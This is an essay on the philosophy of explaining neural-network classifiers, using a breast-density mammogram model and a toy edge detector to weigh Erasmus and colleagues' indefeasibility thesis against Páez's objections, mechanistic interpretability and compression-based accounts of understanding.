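A doctor who wants to know everything that led to a density rating, not only how one filter responded, could ask for the complete trace. A standard ResNet-18 does 1.8 billion multiply-adds per image, so reading the trace at one per second would take her more than 57 years. Erasmus and colleagues hold that the trace's length doesn't make the rating any less explainable.

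### Adding to the list of causes

They call their claim the indefeasibility thesis. It holds that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon less explainable, even if the longer explanation is a bad one. For the causal-mechanical account, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a set of causal processes P and a set of causal interactions I together bring about x. Citing P and I explains x.
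2. Someone discovers further processes or interactions that are relevant to x, perhaps by looking at one process in finer detail. This gives the larger sets P* and I*.
3. P* and I* together also bring about x.
4. So citing P* and I* explains x as well.

The trace of the small network has 17 steps, eight of which are sums of four products. If we list the four multiplications and the addition in each of those eight as separate steps, the eight become 40 and the trace has 49 steps. The longer trace still ends in "vertical edge" and contains everything the shorter one did, so if the 17 steps explain the class, the 49 steps do too.

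This much seems right, but the result is conditional. Step 1 assumes that there is a causal explanation to begin with. Step 2 assumes that the additions are relevant, but a trace alone doesn't give the relevance relations that Salmon came to require, whether it lists 17 steps or 2.3 million.

The thesis also depends on the account of explanation. It holds for Salmon's account because his definitions of processes and interactions set no limit on how many there can be. It fails on the unificationist account if Prasetya is right about complexity. The inductive-statistical account, one of the four that Erasmus and colleagues use, also fits the thesis poorly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hempel thought that penicillin could explain a patient's recovery only if it made recovery highly probable. Further facts about the patient might lower that probability below a half. Erasmus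 and colleagues reply that the explanation is then less successful but the recovery no less explainable. Yet when they introduce the account, they say that a mutated gene can't be used to explain a patient's cancer if it makes the cancer less probable. The thesis is safer on the causal-mechanical account, because adding true details about the causes doesn't remove the original ones.

### Causes and texts

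"Explanation" can mean two things. We might say that a blocked artery is the explanation of a heart attack, or that the explanation is in the doctor's report. On what philosophers call the ontic conception, explanations are the physical causes themselves. Carl Craver says that explanations in this sense can't be right or wrong, or good or bad. He calls the descriptions people give "explanatory texts".

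Páez turns this distinction into a dilemma for the claim that networks are explainable:

- If an explanation is the set of things that produced an output, whether or not anyone knows them, the claim is trivial. Every output that has causes then has an explanation.
- If an explanation is a true text, and the claim is that people can always produce one, the claim is false.

Erasmus and colleagues had already rejected the first option. They write that on a strongly ontic view, networks would be explainable simply because they exist, which isn't what people who call for explainable AI are asking for. They say their concern is with texts, in particular those that machine learning researchers give. Like Craver, they hold that an explanation doesn't have to produce understanding to count as one.

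This choice is slightly at odds with Salmon's account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite his 1984 book for the view that explanations consist of real, physical entities. But on Salmon's account an explanation also traces and describes processes, which a person has to do. One can therefore read the causal-mechanical account as a theory of what a good explanatory text describes.

So the second option in the dilemma is the one that matters. Páez gives two reasons why nobody can produce a true text. The first is that nobody can verify a network's parameters, but anyone who has the file containing them can. The second is that networks are nonlinear, so the effect of one input depends on all the others, which makes it unclear how the weights relate to the features of the image.

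The small network shows this kind of dependence. Lowering the bottom right pixel of the original image from 1 to 0 leaves the probability of "vertical edge" at 0.953. If the pixel to its left is already dark, the same change lowers the probability from 0.953 to 0.905. So how much the bottom right pixel matters depends on the pixel to its left. Both results are still true, and the traces for these images contain every number needed to check them. Nonlinearity makes a general description of the network longer and harder to use, but we can still write a true account of one run.

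For ResNet-18, such an account isn't even very large as a computer file. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the 2.3 million sums in its convolutional layers take up about nine megabytes, roughly as much as a few photographs. Erasmus and colleagues therefore also escape the second half of the dilemma, at least for people who have the model and can record a run.

This response is open to the same objection they made to the ontic conception, which they rejected because it secured their thesis "at the cost of relevance" to the demand for explainable AI. Hardly anyone who makes that demand wants nine megabytes of sums either. They answer that these people want understanding, and that researchers have wrongly called this a demand for explanation.

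They take two points from recent philosophy of understanding. To understand something, a person must have an explanation of it, and must also meet a further condition that doesn't depend on the explanation alone. Philosophers disagree about this condition, which might be a psychological state or the ability to see what a theory implies without exact calculation. On any of these views, understanding depends partly on the person. An engineer may understand a trace that a radiologist doesn't, and complexity can prevent understanding without invalidating the explanation.

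Páez also thinks that understanding should be the goal, but doesn't think it always requires a true explanation. He judges understanding by whether people can use it, for example to say what would happen if something changed or to repair the system. He borrows an example from Henk de Regt about a student who answers correctly that rising carbon dioxide causes global warming. She knows the cause, but to understand the warming she must also grasp how carbon dioxide produces it, which requires a model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect. The doctor with the complete trace, by contrast, has every step between the image and the rating, but still can't say whether a slightly darker scan would have received the same rating.

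Much of the dispute is therefore about the word "explanation". The real disagreement is over whether a simplified model that is strictly false of the network can give someone an understanding of it. Páez thinks it can if it is "true enough" for the purpose, whereas Erasmus and colleagues want the simpler account to be related in a definite way to an explanation someone already has.

### Gas molecules and pixels

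The doctor's problem resembles Woodward's example of the expanding gas, where a record of every molecule's path would not show that many other paths lead to the same pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salmon thought of the individual molecules, but not the gas as a whole, as causal processes. His account therefore seems to require tracing every molecule's path and every collision, which nobody could do for the roughly 6 × 10²³ molecules in a mole of gas. Physicists instead derive the gas's behaviour from general assumptions about molecular speeds and collisions. It is unclear whether this derivation counts as tracing processes in Salmon's sense.

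The omission in a trace is a separate problem from the number of events to be recorded. The two are easy to confuse in a gas, which has so many molecules, but a computer can record a classifier's entire trace and the omission remains. It occurs even in the small network. If each pixel is either 0 or 1, there are 512 possible images. The network classifies 182 of them as "vertical edge" and 182 as "horizontal edge", and the other 148 are ties. The trace for the original image contains nothing about the other 181 images in its class, while the statement that V is greater than H covers all 182.

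V and H play much the same role here as pressure and temperature do for the gas. ResNet-18 has similar quantities just before its last layer, where 512 averages summarise all the earlier computation. The network classified a mammogram as "heterogeneously dense" rather than "scattered areas of density" because a weighted sum of these 512 numbers, plus a constant, was greater than zero. This explanation is exact and far shorter than the trace, and it holds for every image on which the network scores the first category above the second.

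But pressure and temperature mean something apart from the gas's molecules, and we can measure them with a gauge and a thermometer, whereas nobody has told us what the 512 averages stand for. Physicists can also average over molecules of one kind because exchanging two of them doesn't change the pressure, but exchanging V and H in the small network reverses the class. So the statistical shortcut used for gases won't work for a classifier, and researchers have to find out which quantities matter in each network.

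### Turning one explanation into another

As Erasmus and colleagues use the word "interpret", people interpret explanations rather than networks. They start with an explanation they find hard to understand and derive another from it that they hope is easier. Interpretations differ in three ways, and each distinction applies to the trace of a density rating.

| Interpretation | Relation to the first explanation | Applied to the trace of a density rating |
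|---|---|---|
| Partial | Explains the same thing from different premises or by different reasoning | The same rating, explained by the 512 averages and the last layer |
| Total | Changes the explanandum, the explanans and the link between them | An account of numbered filters becomes an account of white tissue |
| Local | Explains a subset of what the other explanation covers | One rating instead of all 8,677 in the test set |
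| Global | Covers the larger set | The weights and architecture, which determine every rating |
| Approximative | Gives similar results by simpler means | A simple model of how much each region contributed |
| Isomorphic | Has the same structure in another form | A decision tree that gives exactly the same ratings |

An interpretation can be classified using each of the three pairs. The explanation by 512 averages, for example, is partial, and is local or global depending on how many ratings it covers.

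Total interpretation carries the most risk. Erasmus and colleagues imagine an explanation containing a variable v that turns out to mean "radiologically white tissue", so that the phrase can replace v throughout. In a trained network, such a replacement is a claim that needs testing. Replacing V with "vertical edge" in the small network would make the explanation easier to read but false for the mirror image, where V is 0 although there is a vertical edge.

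Local interpretation helps less than it first seems to. Erasmus and colleagues suggest that restricting an explanation to one patient presumably makes it less complex. The trace is already restricted to one patient, and it is no shorter for that, because each image goes through the whole network. A restriction shortens the explanation only when part of the rule drops out. Their own example is a network that outputs the absolute value of a number. For positive inputs, one can explain it as a network that returns its input. Similarly, for images in which every row is x, 1, 1, with x no greater than 1, the small network reduces to

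probability of "vertical edge" = 1 / (1 + exp(−3 × (1 − x)))

This covers a narrow family of images, but it is exact and has one variable instead of nine pixels.

An approximation can simplify it further. Near x = 0, the probability is roughly 0.953 − 0.136x. At x = 0.1 this gives 0.939, close to the network's 0.937, but at x = 1 it gives 0.817, while the network gives 0.5. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, also build a simple model of a network's behaviour around one input, usually with many more variables. For a mammogram, the result might be a map of the pixels that contributed most to a rating of "dense".

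Páez objects that such models can't be explanations because they aren't true of the network. He quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that an explanation completely faithful to a model would be the same as the model, so nobody would need the model. That doesn't follow when the explanation covers only part of what the model computes. The rule that V must be greater than H gives the right class every time, and it is much shorter than the network because it doesn't give the probability. An approximation can also be part of a true statement if the statement includes the error. For example, the straight line is within 0.002 of the network's probability at x = 0.1. The danger is that a doctor sees the map of pixels without knowing how closely the simple model fits.

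An isomorphic interpretation avoids the error, but it may not be any easier to understand, just as a person can understand an English sentence but not its exact translation into another language. Most people have used something like a decision tree, and a tree can approximate a network as closely as one likes, but Erasmus and colleagues report that trees derived from useful networks tend to be very large. Pruning a tree makes it easier to read but less accurate. Accuracy therefore conflicts with understanding, as they had said, rather than with explainability.

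Páez also objects that the four accounts can't provide global interpretation, the explanation of a whole model, because they explain particular facts. He concludes that Erasmus and colleagues' theory is incomplete. The objection seems fair for Salmon's account, since a collection of traces, however large, explains individual ratings but not how the network rates mammograms in general.

### Looking for larger parts

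The new mechanist accounts address that general question. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook recommend studying a complex network as biologists study an organism. They say researchers should divide the network's behaviour into smaller tasks, find the parts that carry out each task, and work out how the parts fit together.

Their example of why this matters is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A map of the important pixels would highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why the label counted for more than the fruit. The researchers found units in the network that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding makes the error understandable, and someone who knew about these units could have predicted similar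 errors with other labels. A trace of the apple's classification would include the activations of these units among millions of other numbers.

Kästner and Crook also use the search for such parts to answer people who think that large networks are hopelessly complex. Nobody needs to examine the parameters one at a time, because patterns involve many parameters and often recur. Chris Olah's team studied a circuit in InceptionV1 that detects curves and has more than 50,000 parameters across five layers. They described it in a few sentences. Units that respond to simple edges feed units that respond to rough lines. These feed units that respond to lines and early curves, which in turn feed the units that respond to curves. The team also set the weights of a similar circuit by hand, and it responded to test images much as the original did.

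This reduces 50,000 numbers to a short description, and the rebuilt circuit is good evidence that the description captures most of what the circuit does. The description doesn't yet explain why any image received its class, which would require following the curves through the later layers to the scores. Kästner and Crook admit that the work takes much more time, money and skill than applying a ready-made method, and suggest that it may be worth doing only where a lot is at stake.

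Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, defends a similar approach and discusses what the parts should be. Single nodes are easy to find, but the simple arithmetic each one does reveals little about its contribution to the whole network. Erasmus and colleagues claim that networks pose no problem of decomposition because we can describe them as nodes and signals, but those parts may not have functions that anyone can recognise.

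Better parts can also be more numerous. Rabiza describes a study in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic decomposed a 512-node layer of a small language model into more than 4,000 features, each a combination of node activations. A human evaluator found the features much easier to interpret than the nodes, though there were about eight times as many. Length alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard an explanation is to understand.

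A strict new mechanist would want a complete explanation that includes the hardware. Rabiza concedes that accounts of networks don't meet this standard and calls them "mechanism sketches". Unlike Hempel's explanation-sketches, they omit some of the structure on purpose. Describing the hardware would make most accounts of a network longer but no more useful. Rabiza makes an exception for cases where the hardware affects the result, such as when a self-driving car's processor is too slow.

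### Explanation as compression

Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, following the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld. On this view, understanding a set of observations means having a shorter description that one could use to reproduce them or predict new ones. For a pendulum, the equation of motion and the starting conditions can replace a long list of positions.

They add that not every compression is an explanation, since a zip file is usually no easier to understand than the original. A trained network is another example. The traces for the 8,677 test mammograms would take up about 80 gigabytes if the images had the standard size. The weights take up about 45 megabytes and, together with the images and the network's design, are enough to recompute all the traces. The network is therefore a very good compression of its own traces, but people still find it hard to understand.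 Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that we know each part of a network but do not understand the system.

They therefore look for compressions that people can follow and that match how the network works. They call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's own at each layer. For black and white images, a printed list of the 182 that count as vertical edges would give the small network's answers, but it would not be faithful because it has no intermediate values. The rule that compares V with H is more faithful because the two averages occur in the network, at steps 11 and 12.

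The two requirements are in tension. A description that matched the network perfectly at every layer would have to include every signal, which would make it the trace again. The rule about V and H gives no values for the feature maps, so by this standard it is faithful only to the end of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want causal-mechanistic explanations to have no unexplained gaps between cause and effect. An explanation can meet this demand with fewer, larger steps, as the description of the curve circuit does when it goes from lines to curves, but then someone has to decide how large a step can be before it counts as a gap.

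They accept that this depends on the purpose, and quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". For the small network, explaining the class requires only the sign of V − H, explaining the probability requires its size, and explaining a fault in one sum requires the trace.

It is an open question whether large networks have short and faithful explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks use to handle new cases. They think the search for short and faithful explanations is intractable without this principle. Kästner and Crook see little reason to doubt that people can grasp what networks learn, since scientists often invent new concepts for unfamiliar things. Rabiza is more cautious, because some of the features networks use may be too subtle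 for people to recognise. The curve circuit supports the optimists in one case, but curves were already a familiar concept. Radiologists might have no name for a feature that helps a network rate breast density.
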